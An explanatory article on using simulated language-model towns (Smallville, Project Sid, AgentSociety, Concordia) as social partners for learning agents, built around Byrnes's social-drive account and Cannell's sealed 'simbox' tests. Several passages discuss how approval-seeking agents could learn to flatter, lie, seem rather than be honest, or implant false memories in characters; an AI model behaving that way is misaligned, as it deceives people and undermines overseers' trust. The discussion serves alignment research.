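# Language-model characters as social partners for learning agents

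## Why raise a learning agent among simulated people, and what would it need from them?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a description of a person (a persona) and of a situation, it writes what that person might say or do next. The simulated person is a character, and the language model that produces it is the character's base model. One base model can run a whole town of characters. Game makers, social scientists and companies that test chatbots all use characters. A less explored use is as company for an artificial agent that is still learning how to treat people.

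That agent, the learner, is a separate system. Its behaviour and motives change with experience, whereas the characters' base model normally stays as it was when the simulation began. (The learner may itself contain a language model, which makes the two easy to confuse.)

The usual way to train a learner through its own actions is reinforcement learning. The learner observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, the training algorithm adjusts the learner's behaviour to raise the expected total reward, commonly written r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ a little below 1 so that later rewards count for less. A reward function computes each reward. It is easy to write for a chess player, which can receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but nobody has solved the problem of writing one for an agent that should end up honest and considerate.

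### Drives plus experience

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety at the organisation Astera, looks for the answer in people. The machine he has in mind is a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind, that learns by algorithms similar to the brain's. On his account the brain also runs reinforcement learning, and the genes supply its reward function: pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and so on through dozens of items that he calls innate drives. Some of those drives respond to other people. His proposal fits on one line:

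suitable innate social drives + suitable life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals and values

Byrnes calls this somewhat oversimplified. The first term would come from neuroscience. Researchers would work out how human social drives operate, weaken or remove unwanted ones (he mentions schadenfreude, rage and lust for power), and write the rest into the reward function. They would trust the agent because they understood how its motives arose, even though they had not specified those motives directly.

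Byrnes argues that the second term alone, raising the machine in a loving family, is not enough, though people who first hear of the problem often suggest it. He points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with affection and firm boundaries, and the stories often end in terrible injuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety, made the underlying argument earlier in a blog post, *Detached Lever Fallacy*. Children respond to kindness as they do because evolution built that response into them. An agent that only wants to maximise paperclips will still want only that after the kindest of childhoods, because nothing in it turns kind treatment into kindness. Anyone who wants an agent to become kind when people treat it kindly has to design it to respond that way.

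Experience matters too. People from radically different cultures arrive at different ideas of a good life, and Byrnes cites feral children and Romanian orphanages as examples of the effects of extreme deprivation. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk and colleagues (2017) propose first reverse-engineering the human social instincts and installing them in the agent, then raising it in a loving human family. Byrnes agrees with this order and thinks the family would probably work, but he doubts that it is necessary, practical or the best choice.

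Raising the learner among characters instead of in a human family makes it harder to predict how it will turn out. If the learner resembled a human in every respect, its designers could expect it to turn out as humans do, but it will differ in both its drives and its experience. The reverse-engineering will be incomplete (Byrnes thinks a realistic hope is the 20% of the circuitry behind 80% of the behaviour), and the learner is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Its designers therefore need a detailed account of how drives and experience combine to produce motives, and nobody has written one. That account would also have to cover the effects of replacing the family with characters, which moves the learner's experience further from the human case.

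### What live human company would cost

Byrnes's practical objection to raising the agent in a human family is the difference in speed. A silicon chip can switch every half a nanosecond, while he estimates, with low confidence, that most operations of neurons are accurate to about 5 milliseconds, which is ten million times longer. Even if programmers were 10,000 times less skilled than the brain at spreading the work over parallel hardware, the agent would still run 1,000 times faster than a person, and 20 years of experience would fit into about a week.

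Requiring thousands of hours of live conversation with people would make training much slower. Three thousand hours would take 125 days around the clock, about seventeen times as long as the rest of the upbringing. Developers may also need many training runs before one succeeds. A team that insisted on live conversation would fall far behind any team that believed, rightly or wrongly, that it didn't need it. Byrnes concludes that researchers should look for any way to reduce real-time interaction that still produces prosocial motives.

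The numbers are uncertain, as he says himself, and the true speed-up could be much lower or even higher. At ten times human speed, 20 years of experience take two years, and 125 days of conversation look tolerable. Copies also help. Ten copies of the agent could talk to ten people for an hour and then merge what they had learned, which might teach almost as much as ten hours in a row. This works better for conversations on different topics than for a friendship, which needs the same two individuals and a lot of time.

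Characters are attractive because they are available at any hour and in any number, and they reply quickly, though not instantly. Byrnes's argument is a reason to use live human contact sparingly, but not a reason to simulate people, and he suggests saving the time with video. Whether simulated company could work depends on what the agent's drives respond to.

### Sympathy reward and approval reward

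Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) distinguishes rewards, innate drives and desires, which people mix up in everyday talk. A reward is a signal inside the brain. Eating cheese may trigger a reward in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not one. An innate drive is the fixed circuit that produces the signal. A desire is a learned concept, such as world peace or a nap, that now seems good in itself because it was active just before a reward arrived. The brain unlearns a desire that does not keep capturing a real pattern in the rewards. Designers could install drives directly, but whether the learner comes to desire, say, keeping its promises depends on what those drives reward over its lifetime.

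Byrnes hypothesises that a single brain circuit underlies a large part of human social behaviour. He sorts the circuit's output by whether your brain classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about you at the time.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy reward: their pleasure feels good, their suffering feels bad | Approval reward: their good opinion feels good, their bad opinion feels bad |
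| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation reward: picking a fight with them feels good |

Reward can be written roughly as s × a × f, though this shorthand is not Byrnes's own. The factor f is the positive or negative feeling that one attributes to the other person, and s is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The factor a is the bodily arousal that the person provokes, which tracks how important they seem, so the distress of someone who seems not to matter moves us less. Byrnes would leave the bottom row out of an AGI, and one simple way to do so is to keep s above zero.

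Sympathy reward makes people want to relieve suffering, but because another's distress is unpleasant to witness, they can also get relief by looking away or by deciding that the sufferer is unimportant, not quite a person, or actually fine. Byrnes fears a worse outcome with a very powerful agent, which might keep all of humanity on heroin drips if it simply wanted people to feel good. He relies on approval reward to counter this, because people generally disapprove of being drugged against their will.

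*Social drives 2* (2025) is about approval reward, from which Byrnes derives three familiar motives: seeking credit and avoiding blame, wanting others to like and admire us, and following norms. When the first goes well we call it a desire to help, but it can also lead people to feign ignorance of problems, compete for credit, sugar-coat, lie and flatter. The drive favours whatever wins the approval of the people who matter to the learner, such as rigorous analytic philosophy in one circle and skateboarding in another. It therefore favours honesty only when those people approve of it.

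Imagining an absent friend's admiration immediately gives a weak version of the reward that real admiration would give. Byrnes suspects that many people think about how they look to others thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. He uses this habit to explain pride and self-image, including why people's sense of who they are is skewed so strongly towards what their friends and idols admire.

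### How fixed circuitry could recognise admiration

All this assumes that a circuit fixed in advance can react to an event like "she admires me", and it is not obvious how it could. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of Byrnes's online series on brain-like AGI (last revised in March 2025), gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics seems to imply that she thinks he is stupid. Everything he knows about Rita, politics and the implications of remarks consists of unlabeled patterns that his cortex learned during his life. His genes cannot simply have wired the innate circuit to the right pattern, since that pattern did not exist yet. A learning process might find the connection, but only if something supplied it with correct answers to learn from. This is a version of the symbol-grounding problem, and a programmer who writes the reward function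 before training begins faces it too.

Byrnes starts with easier cases, such as imprinting in goslings. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, normally its mother, and follows it from then on. He proposes that a crude innate detector fires at anything roughly mother-like, which can include boots and boxes. While it fires, a small learned predictor adjusts to recognise whatever is in view. When the critical period ends, the predictor stops changing, and the circuit that controls following can use its output permanently.

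When a toddler meets a stranger, an innate detector registers an adult and triggers fear by default. If the stranger stays, plays and does no harm, the child relaxes, and the predictor learns to predict safety with this particular adult. At the next meeting, this prediction overrides the default fear. In both sketches, a simple detector supplies the first labels, and a learned predictor extends them to cases the detector could never have identified.

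A simple detector cannot pick out admiration, however, so Byrnes relies on what he calls transient empathetic simulation. The brain's pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" partly overlaps with its pattern for "my stomach is getting punched". A predictor that has learned to trigger a cringe at one's own injury will therefore send a weaker cringe signal at someone else's. This gives the innate circuitry a usable sign of what another person feels, and the circuitry can then produce its own reaction, such as pleasure at a friend's joy or envy at a rival's.

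The agent must also register whether a feeling is its own or someone else's. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes that faces, gaits and voices trigger an innate signal meaning roughly "I am thinking of another human", which briefly shuts out attention to one's own bodily sensations. The brain then treats any feeling it registers at that instant as the other person's. If that person has just turned and made eye contact, they are very likely thinking about you, and their pleasure works as approval.

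Byrnes is very confident in the innate detectors and learned predictors, and fairly confident in the read-out of feelings, which is a newer part of his account. He considers the particular social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the neuron groups that would mark someone as friend or enemy. Anyone building approval reward today would therefore be working from a hypothesis about the brain rather than a known circuit.

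### What a partner would have to supply

If the drives work roughly as Byrnes describes, the learner needs the four things below from the people around it. This list is derived from his account. Researchers have not established it, and a different theory of the drives would change it.

The drive needs detectable cues. Human detectors respond to faces, movement and voices, and a world made of text has none of these. Designers would need a substitute that detects when a person is present and estimates how that person feels. A second language model, called a judge model, could read each character's words and score the approval in them, or the simulation could report each character's mood directly. Either way, the reward depends on the estimate. If a character hides contempt behind politeness and the estimate reflects the politeness, the learner is rewarded for making someone despise it. Byrnes's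 own mechanism also relies on overlap between the learner's feelings and other people's. An agent that has never had anything like a body that can be hurt would have few feelings to provide that overlap, so designers would have to supply feelings or find a way to do without them.

The characters' reactions also have to depend on what the learner did. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms adjust behaviour according to how far a reward differs from the average. If a character is equally pleased whether the learner helps, lies or does nothing, that difference is zero, and the learner may learn that talking to characters is pleasant but nothing about helping. Reactions that depend on appearances are nearly as bad. Byrnes expects seeming honest to be easier to learn than being honest, because the other person's immediate response depends on how the learner comes across. A useful partner would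 therefore sometimes check a claim, hear another version from a neighbour, or find out a week later that the learner hadn't kept a promise, and would be annoyed at what it found.

The learner needs simulated people who persist as individuals. Approval reward gives extra weight to friends and idols; for example, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. The toddler's fear fades only because the same adult comes back. And imagining what a friend would think requires a friend with settled opinions. If a character forgets the learner between conversations, or is strict on Monday and easy-going on Tuesday for no reason, the learner can't build a reputation with it or form a stable idea of what it would approve of.

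Finally, the learner needs to meet a realistic range of people and kinds of disapproval. Displeasure is half of approval reward, so the learner needs practice in being blamed. Norms belong to particular circles, so a learner that grew up among one sort of person would absorb their norms and might assume everyone shares them. It should also meet people who exploit it. *Social drives 1* points out that anyone who cares about your wellbeing can be manipulated through the emotions you show or fake. A learner with sympathy reward and no experience of false tears would be easy to manipulate. Some of the characters should even be spiteful, though designers may not want spite in the learner itself. Byrnes worries that leaving a major emotion out of an agent altogether could impair its ability to read that emotion in others.

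### Cannell's simulated worlds

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, has already proposed testing designs for altruistic agents in "simboxes", closed simulations from which the agents cannot reach the outside world. The simplest useful version, he writes, could be a text role-playing game run by a language model. Each agent would type commands, including things to say to others, and the model would describe what that agent observes. More elaborate versions would resemble Minecraft and eventually a fully realistic world, usually a fantasy setting in which magic takes the place of technology.

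Cannell distinguishes the agents under test, which try to steer events, from the world's other inhabitants. The simulation generates those inhabitants along with the landscape, and its only objective is to predict what would happen next. He mostly imagines small societies of test agents, with generated people filling out the population. But he allows that a world with a single test agent could be useful, and everyone that agent met would be generated.

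His agents would first learn under a selfish objective called empowerment, which means maximising the mutual information between an agent's actions and what it later observes. An agent with this objective seeks situations in which its choices make a large difference. To do this, it has to predict the others around it, so it builds models of what they want. The designer then connects those models to the agent's own objective, so that by the end of its development it works for what others want, or for their power to get it.

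Making the connection is the symbol-grounding problem again. Cannell proposes correlation-guided proxy matching, in which a simple built-in circuit computes a rough version, or proxy, of the wanted concept, and the learned circuit whose activity correlates with the proxy is the one to connect. Unlike evolution, engineers could also train some early agents, find the circuits that represent other agents' interests, and reuse those as the built-in proxy in later agents.

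To score agents, Cannell would steer them into situations where their choices affect others and have panels of human judges rate the results. The agents would never learn of the ratings, so they could not adapt to them. At the end of a large simulation, the winner might have to choose between permanent power over the world and giving its own life to resurrect everyone else.

The essay proposes a design and reports no experiment. The design requires less of the inhabitants than Byrnes's drives do. Cannell's agent needs others with recognisable goals that it can help or hinder, but it does not matter whether they think well of it. He also wants agents that have no idea of computers or simulations, and worlds without religions in which a god rewards good conduct after death, because an agent that believed in such a judgement would have selfish reasons to behave well. This condition is harder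 for language-model characters to meet, because a base model's training text includes a great deal about both subjects, and designers would have to keep its villagers from bringing them up.

### Watching instead of taking part

Byrnes is less convinced that a learner needs much interaction. He says he is unusually inclined to emphasise learning by watching people over learning by interacting with them, and suggests that interaction might be helpful but not essential. He draws on David Lancy's *Anthropology of Childhood*, which concludes that culture is rarely passed on through active teaching and that Western families overrate such teaching. Even a child watching from the edge of a group chooses what to attend to, guesses what people will do next, and practises alone afterwards.

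For an AGI this would mean video. Video can be played at any speed, so the learner isn't limited to the pace of live people. People can also label it in advance, for instance by marking which figures deserve admiration, so that the learner imitates those figures. This would give them more control than a parent has over whom a teenager admires. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether it would work. The labelling idea also rests on his earlier account in *Valence & Liking / Admiring*. In June 2026 he added a notice to that post saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading and directing readers to his two essays on social drives instead.

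Those essays make the case for video alone look weaker. Approval reward arises mainly when another person reacts to you, and nobody in a recording reacts to the viewer. Video could show the learner what people praise and whom they despise. It could even provide idols whose approval the learner imagines, as people do with film characters. But imagined approval is only a weaker substitute for real approval, and Byrnes has left open whether it can keep someone decent for long without occasional contact with people who might catch them out. If he is right about watching, the learner needs far fewer hours of interaction, though probably more than none, and those hours have to meet the requirements above.

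The learner could also observe the inhabitants of a simulated town at length before speaking to any of them, and the simulation could label every mood and grudge. For this to work, the characters would need to carry on their own lives when the learner is not there.

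## How does a town of generative agents work?

The best-known town of generative agents is Smallville, a village of 25 characters in a simple video game in the style of *The Sims*. It has a café, a pharmacy, a college and a park. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues ran every character on the same model, a version of ChatGPT called gpt-3.5-turbo. They added software around it instead of training it further. *The Energy Society* (2026), a paper on cooperation under survival pressure, still treats their work as a central example of its kind.

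A base model produces each reply from the text in its prompt and keeps nothing afterwards. The prompt also has a maximum length, called the context window. The Smallville software therefore keeps a written record for each character and adds the parts relevant at the moment to the prompt. A character that works this way is called a generative agent.

### Memory and recall

Each character starts with a one-paragraph description. John Lin's says that he is a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy, and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The software splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as one of John's first memories. From then on, the game sends him descriptions of whatever happens within his field of view. The software adds each observation, from an empty refrigerator to a conversation about a party, to his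 memory stream, which is a list of plain English sentences. Each entry records when it was created and when it was last retrieved.

The list soon outgrows the prompt. Summarising it gave poor results: when the prompt contained a summary of everything that had happened to Isabella, who works at the café, and someone asked what she was passionate about, she talked about collaborations and cleanliness. So the software scores every memory against the current situation and includes the highest-scoring ones that fit:

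score = recency + importance + relevance

The formula can weight each term differently, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

- Recency is 0.995 to the power *h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the base model gives when the memory is new. Cleaning up a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
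- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to a query, such as a question about the person who has just walked in. The software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is near 1 when the texts are about the same thing.

Before adding the terms, the software rescales each one so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

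Suppose that a learner called Ada promised to help Isabella decorate the café and never came. Forty hours later Ada walks in, and the software searches Isabella's memories for her relationship with Ada. Three memories compete, with hypothetical figures:

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity to query | Rescaled terms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria is bringing Klaus to the party | 10 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.75 + 1 + 0.33 | 2.08 |
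| Ada promised to help and didn't come | 40 | 7 | 0.8 | 0 + 0.83 + 1 | 1.83 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |

The gossip about Maria ranks first, although the query was about Ada. The broken promise ranks second, so a prompt with room for only one memory omits it, and Isabella gives Ada a friendly welcome.

Recency decays slowly, and a memory takes nearly six days to lose half of it. But rescaling lowers the broken promise's score here, because it stretches a small difference (0.82 against 0.995) over the whole range from 0 to 1. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, so a grudge lasts longer if the character keeps going back to it. If Isabella had complained about Ada to a neighbour an hour earlier, and the software had retrieved the memory for that conversation, it would now score 2.83 and easily rank first.

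### Reflection, plans and reactions

Park and colleagues added reflection so that characters could draw conclusions from their observations. Without reflection, a student named Klaus chose Wolfgang, whom he often passed in the dormitory but hardly knew, when a user asked which acquaintance he would most like to spend an hour with. When his memory included reflections that he and Maria both cared about research, he chose Maria. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software shows the base model the character's 100 latest memories and asks for the three most salient questions it could answer from them. The software retrieves memories for each question, then asks the model for conclusions that cite the memories supporting them. It stores these conclusions in the memory stream, so later reflections can build on them.

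A learner would also acquire a reputation through reflection. After Ada broke a few promises, Isabella's stream might contain the sentence "Ada is unreliable", with pointers to the evidence, and that sentence could affect conversations unrelated to decorations.

Planning keeps a character's day coherent. When the researchers described the time and prompted the base model for Klaus's next action, it had him eat lunch at 12, 12:30 and 1. The software therefore prompts the base model for a plan of the whole day in five to eight parts, then breaks the plan down into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. At each time step, it also prompts the model to decide whether the character should continue or react to what it has just seen. When John sees Eddy walking in the garden, the software retrieves what John knows about Eddy, the base model generates the suggestion that John ask Eddy about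 his music, and the software rewrites the rest of John's plan from that moment. If the two start talking, the base model writes each line using the speaker's memories of the other.

Each character knows only the parts of the village it has visited, and its knowledge of a place can go out of date until it returns. Characters can therefore be wrong, discover their mistakes later, and learn things from each other. Human users can also enter the village as newcomers. The inhabitants greet them, remember what they do and form opinions of them, as they do with one another. A learning agent could enter the same way, although Smallville has nothing that would turn those opinions into a reward.

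### What the raters compared

To test the architecture, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two game days. They asked 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflection. Some were factual, such as who was running for mayor, and others described a small emergency, such as a burning breakfast. Each question got five answers in the character's name. The full architecture produced one, versions that could not use some or all of the memory stream produced three, and a human crowdworker wrote the fifth after watching a replay of the character's life and looking through its memories.

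The researchers recruited a hundred U.S. adults online to watch replays and rank the answers from most to least believable. The researchers then converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live uses to rank players.

| Source of the answer | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworker | 22.95 |
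| No access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. Assuming TrueSkill's default settings, which the paper doesn't confirm, a rater would prefer the full architecture to the version without reflections about 69% of the time, and to the crowdworker about 88% of the time. Park and colleagues also describe the gap between top and bottom as eight standard deviations, but this standard deviation is TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as rankings accumulate, rather than a measure of how much the raters differed.

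The ranking is good evidence that memory, plans and reflections each help. If anything, the test understates their value, because the weaker versions answered for characters that had lived their two days with the full architecture. The comparison with humans is much weaker evidence. Nobody selected the crowdworkers for acting ability, and the researchers checked only one answer from each worker, for coherent sentences and the right voice. Four of the 25 sets of answers failed this check, and other workers redid them. Park and colleagues present the human answers as a basic level of competence, not as the best a person could do.

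### News, a party and new acquaintances

The second test let all 25 characters live together for two game days. At the start, only Sam knew he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew she wanted to give a Valentine's Day party at the café. By the end, eight characters knew about Sam's candidacy and thirteen about the party, counting Sam and Isabella. The researchers checked each character's claim to know against its memory stream and found the conversation in which it had heard the news.

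Acquaintance grew faster. Two characters counted as acquainted if each said it knew of the other. About 50 of the 300 possible pairs were acquainted at the start and about 222 at the end, which raised the network density from 0.167 to 0.74. The characters made up six of the 453 answers behind these figures.

Five of the twelve characters who had heard about the party came. Three others had conflicting commitments, including a painter who was busy with an exhibition. The other four said they were interested but had not planned to go. The researchers had supplied Isabella's wish to give the party and Maria's crush on Klaus. The invitations, the decorating and Maria's decision to ask Klaus to come with her arose from the simulation.

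The spread of news may be the most useful result for a learner, since one character can hear about what the learner did to another. But news didn't spread very reliably. After two days, 17 of the 25 characters still hadn't heard who was running for mayor.

### Where the characters went wrong

The characters sometimes failed to recall what they had heard. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy but told the interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely. Tom remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but wasn't sure there was a party. The characters rarely made up whole events, but they did embellish. Isabella said that Sam would make an announcement the next day, though nobody had told her this. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, because the base model had learned about the economist of the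 same name.

The agents also misread social rules that people take for granted. Some walked into an occupied one-person dormitory bathroom, assuming that it had room for several people, as most dormitory bathrooms do. A few entered shops after closing time. As they learned about more places, some began having lunch in the bar. The researchers suggest that describing each place's rules explicitly would probably fix the first two kinds of error, but nobody could write down every unspoken rule a learner might need.

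The characters' politeness matters more for learning agents. Mei often greeted her own husband formally and ended by telling him it had been good to talk, as always. Other characters suggested ideas for Isabella's party that didn't suit her, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she rarely said no. Over time her interests shifted towards theirs, until she told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect the cause is instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a chat model to follow requests helpfully. A learner could get its way with a character like Isabella just by asking, and would get little practice in being refused.

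"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" also warns that someone might talk a character into remembering an event that never happened. The paper doesn't test this, but a learner rewarded for approval would have an incentive to win it this way.

### Believable is a lower standard than human

Park and colleagues draw on a tradition in which a believable character is one that gives an illusion of life, and they compare their characters to animated Disney characters. An observer judges believability by asking whether the character might plausibly say a given line. Fidelity to human behaviour depends instead on how often real people in the same position would say it.

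Those frequencies matter to a learner. Forgiveness and anger are both believable responses to a broken promise. A town where 19 out of 20 characters forgive might look fine to anyone reading one conversation at a time, yet teach the learner that promises hardly matter. Nobody compared Smallville's party attendance or gossip with those of a real village. The crowdworkers' low rating also suggests that believable answers can differ from what real people would say, since raters preferred the machine's answers to those of actual people, though people paid to play someone else may answer less naturally than usual. In 2024 Park's group turned to fidelity, building agents from interviews with real people.

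The characters in Smallville changed only because the text in their memory streams changed; none of them learned by reinforcement. Isabella's new interest in literature, for example, was an accumulation of sentences about literature. The experiment is therefore evidence about the social partners a learning agent could have, but not about how the agent would develop among them.

### Larger towns

The company Altera put groups of 10 to more than 1,000 characters into the video game Minecraft. Its report, *Project Sid* (2024), describes how characters can say one thing and do another when separate parts of the software handle speech and action. A character asked for a pickaxe might answer "Sure thing!" and then wander off to explore. In Altera's design, called PIANO, about ten modules run at the same time, but only one makes the high-level decisions. It uses a filtered summary of information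 from the others, then sends its decision to the modules that control speech and action. This would help a learning agent, which can't learn much about promises from neighbours that break them only because their speech and actions are poorly coordinated.

Another module estimates how others feel about the character. In one experiment, a chef with a limited supply of food gave more to the characters he felt valued him most. In villages of 30 characters with identical personalities and a shared goal, the characters settled into lasting roles such as farmer, guard and blacksmith when they had this module, but their roles were alike and didn't last when it was removed. In a society with a 20% tax, characters paid about that much. After opponents of taxation persuaded the voters to lower the rate to 5–10%, payments fell to 9%.

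The largest run that Altera analysed had 500 characters, because runs of more than 1,000 overloaded the game server and left some characters unresponsive. Twenty priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, tried to convert the rest, and the number of converts was still rising after two hours. But Altera permanently counted any character who said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, so one that mocked the religion would have counted too. Altera lists as a limitation that its characters lack robust innate drives such as survival, curiosity and community.

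*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives its characters something closer to drives. Each character has needs, arranged from hunger and rest up to company and personal growth, and makes plans to satisfy the most pressing one. The simulation also scores each character's six emotions and its attitudes to particular topics from 0 to 10, and the closeness of each of its relationships from 0 to 100. Approval reward could use these scores directly, but they would only be as good as the base model's judgement, since the same model rates the emotions and writes the dialogue.

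Piao and colleagues simulated more than 10,000 characters and 5 million interactions, but most of the interactions weren't social. Of the roughly 492 interactions a character had each day, about 466 were requests for information about the city, and 9 were messages to other characters. They also ran smaller experiments and compared some of the results with real events. In one, the share of 1,000 characters who travelled fell from 70–90% to about 30% when Hurricane Dorian reached a simulated Columbia, South Carolina, and then recovered. Phone-location records for the real city show a similar pattern.

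The gun control experiment is less reassuring. All the characters who received only messages from the other side moved towards it, with 89% becoming more moderate and the other 11% changing sides. People are usually more stubborn about politics, so a learner that grew up in such a town might overestimate how persuasive a good argument can be.

Larger towns also have to run fast enough for the learner. Smallville's two game days took several real days and cost thousands of dollars. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents*, ran the AgentSociety software with a small base model on 24 graphics processors. With 30,000 characters, five minutes of town life took 252 seconds at best, barely faster than real time. With 1,000 characters, it took about 13 seconds, roughly 23 times faster than real time. At that rate, 20 years of town life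 would take almost eleven months. Conversation speeds up less, because each call to the base model took about 4.6 seconds and returned around 45 words, which a person could say in under 20 seconds. A learner that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, as in Byrnes's estimate, would spend nearly all of a conversation waiting for replies.

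## How does Concordia run a social world, and where would a learner fit in?

Smallville's world is a video game, and its makers had to draw the map and furnish it. Concordia, a free software library from Google DeepMind, uses a language model for most of that work. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) borrows the arrangement from tabletop role-playing games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which players say what they want to do and a game master tells them what happens. In Concordia, the characters are the players, and the game master is another piece of software built around a base model. A designer can set up a small-town election or a quarrel over a crashed car by describing it in English, and needs to write code only for the parts that must be exact.

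### Characters made of components

A Concordia character has the same kind of searchable memory as a Smallville character. The difference lies between memory and action, where the designer chooses a set of components. Each component keeps a short text about one aspect of the character, such as her plan for the day or her finances. Some components prompt the base model to summarise the relevant memories. Others are ordinary code, like a hunger component that counts calories. To produce an action, the software joins the texts together and prompts the base model for what the character does next:

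a ~ p( · | z¹, z², … )

The z's are the components' texts, p is the base model's probability distribution over continuations, and ~ means the software draws the action a from that distribution.

The simplest useful set of components is based on the work of the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen, who held that people act as though they were answering three questions. What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this? Unlike the learner, a character built this way has no reward function, so it pursues a goal only if its text describes someone who would.

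### From attempt to event

Suppose that Isabella, the café worker from Smallville, lives in a Concordia town. She has $12 and wants party lights that cost $20. Her turn goes roughly like this:

1. The game master's components update, and some of them send her observations, for example that she is in Tom's shop and has $12.
2. The observations enter her memory, and her own components update. Her plan now mentions the lights.
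3. Her base model writes "Isabella buys the lights from Tom." This is only an attempt.
4. The game master's components process the attempt. One of them is a piece of code that stores everyone's money, and it finds that she can't pay.
5. The game master's base model receives the components' texts and the attempt, and writes an event statement: "Isabella asks for the lights but is $8 short, so Tom keeps them."
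6. The event statement enters the game master's memory, and the components update again. Her balance stays at $12. Tom and anyone else in the shop receive an observation of what happened.

The balance is a grounded variable, a quantity that the program tracks separately from the story. If Isabella tells the whole town that she is rich, her balance is still $12. The program can track votes, goods and the stock of fish in a lake in the same way. But events reach the components as sentences, so if a component relies on a language model to extract the price from a sentence and the model misreads it, the component can record the wrong number.

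Everything without a grounded variable depends on the game master's common sense. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) tested this in 200 small simulations. In one, a character asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. The researchers varied which of the two characters knew about the handle, so that the sensible response depended on what the listener could infer about the speaker. The base model often picked actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs, and had trouble generating coherent effects of those actions. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may do much better. But a learner finds out how its actions affect people only through event statements, so a designer would want to repeat this test with whatever model runs the town.

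### What changed after 2023

*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes Concordia's second version. Characters and the game master are now the same kind of object, called an entity, which can also represent a company or a court. Each entity has exactly one component that produces its action and any number that supply context. Designers can choose whether characters act all at once (as in a market), in turn (as in a conversation) or whenever they like (as on social media).

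The single acting component is the obvious place to attach a learner. A designer could give one entity in the town an acting component that calls the learner instead of the base model, without changing the rest of the town. According to the 2023 paper, a component could run a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The second paper also warns that one scenario can't work equally well as a fair test, a good story and a realistic simulation. This matters for a learner's upbringing, because a game master set up to tell satisfying stories might follow every apology with a reconciliation, and the learner would come to expect one.

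Making a simulation realistic can take a lot of adjustment. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used Concordia to re-run classic psychology experiments. In one, a character called Priya spends 30 minutes turning pegs on a board, and the experimenter then offers her $5 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. In the original 1959 experiment, people who told this lie for a small payment later rated the task more highly. Leon Festinger proposed that the conflict between what they thought and what they had said made them uncomfortable, and that changing their opinion relieved the discomfort.

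Matyas and colleagues turned this theory and two rival ones into chains of components. The Festinger character lists its attitudes, beliefs and recent behaviour, looks for a contradiction, and checks whether it matters. If so, the character generates three ways to resolve it and stores the most plausible one in memory as a thought. Characters built on each of the three theories reproduced the known shifts in opinion. A character with the same base model but no such chain didn't change its attitude in any experiment.

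The researchers reached these results by repeatedly adjusting the scenes. Early on, for instance, every character waited in the same café before the experiment, and this upset some of them for reasons unrelated to the pegs, so the researchers let each character generate its own place to wait. They document this tuning and regard it as part of the method, but it makes the match with human results weak evidence that untuned characters would behave like people. For a learner's designer, the character that never changed its mind may be the more important finding, because it suggests that a town will lack some ordinary human reactions unless someone builds them in.

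### The same economy with learners and with characters

Characters and reinforcement learners can behave differently under the same rules. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) builds one small economy twice, once with agents trained by reinforcement learning and once in Concordia. In both versions, three expert builders and three novices gather or trade wood, stone and iron, build and sell houses, and sell building skill. They pay taxes, which go towards producing more of the three materials. Under the "libertarian" system each agent decides where its own taxes go, under the "utilitarian" system a central planner decides, and under a mixed system the planner follows a vote.

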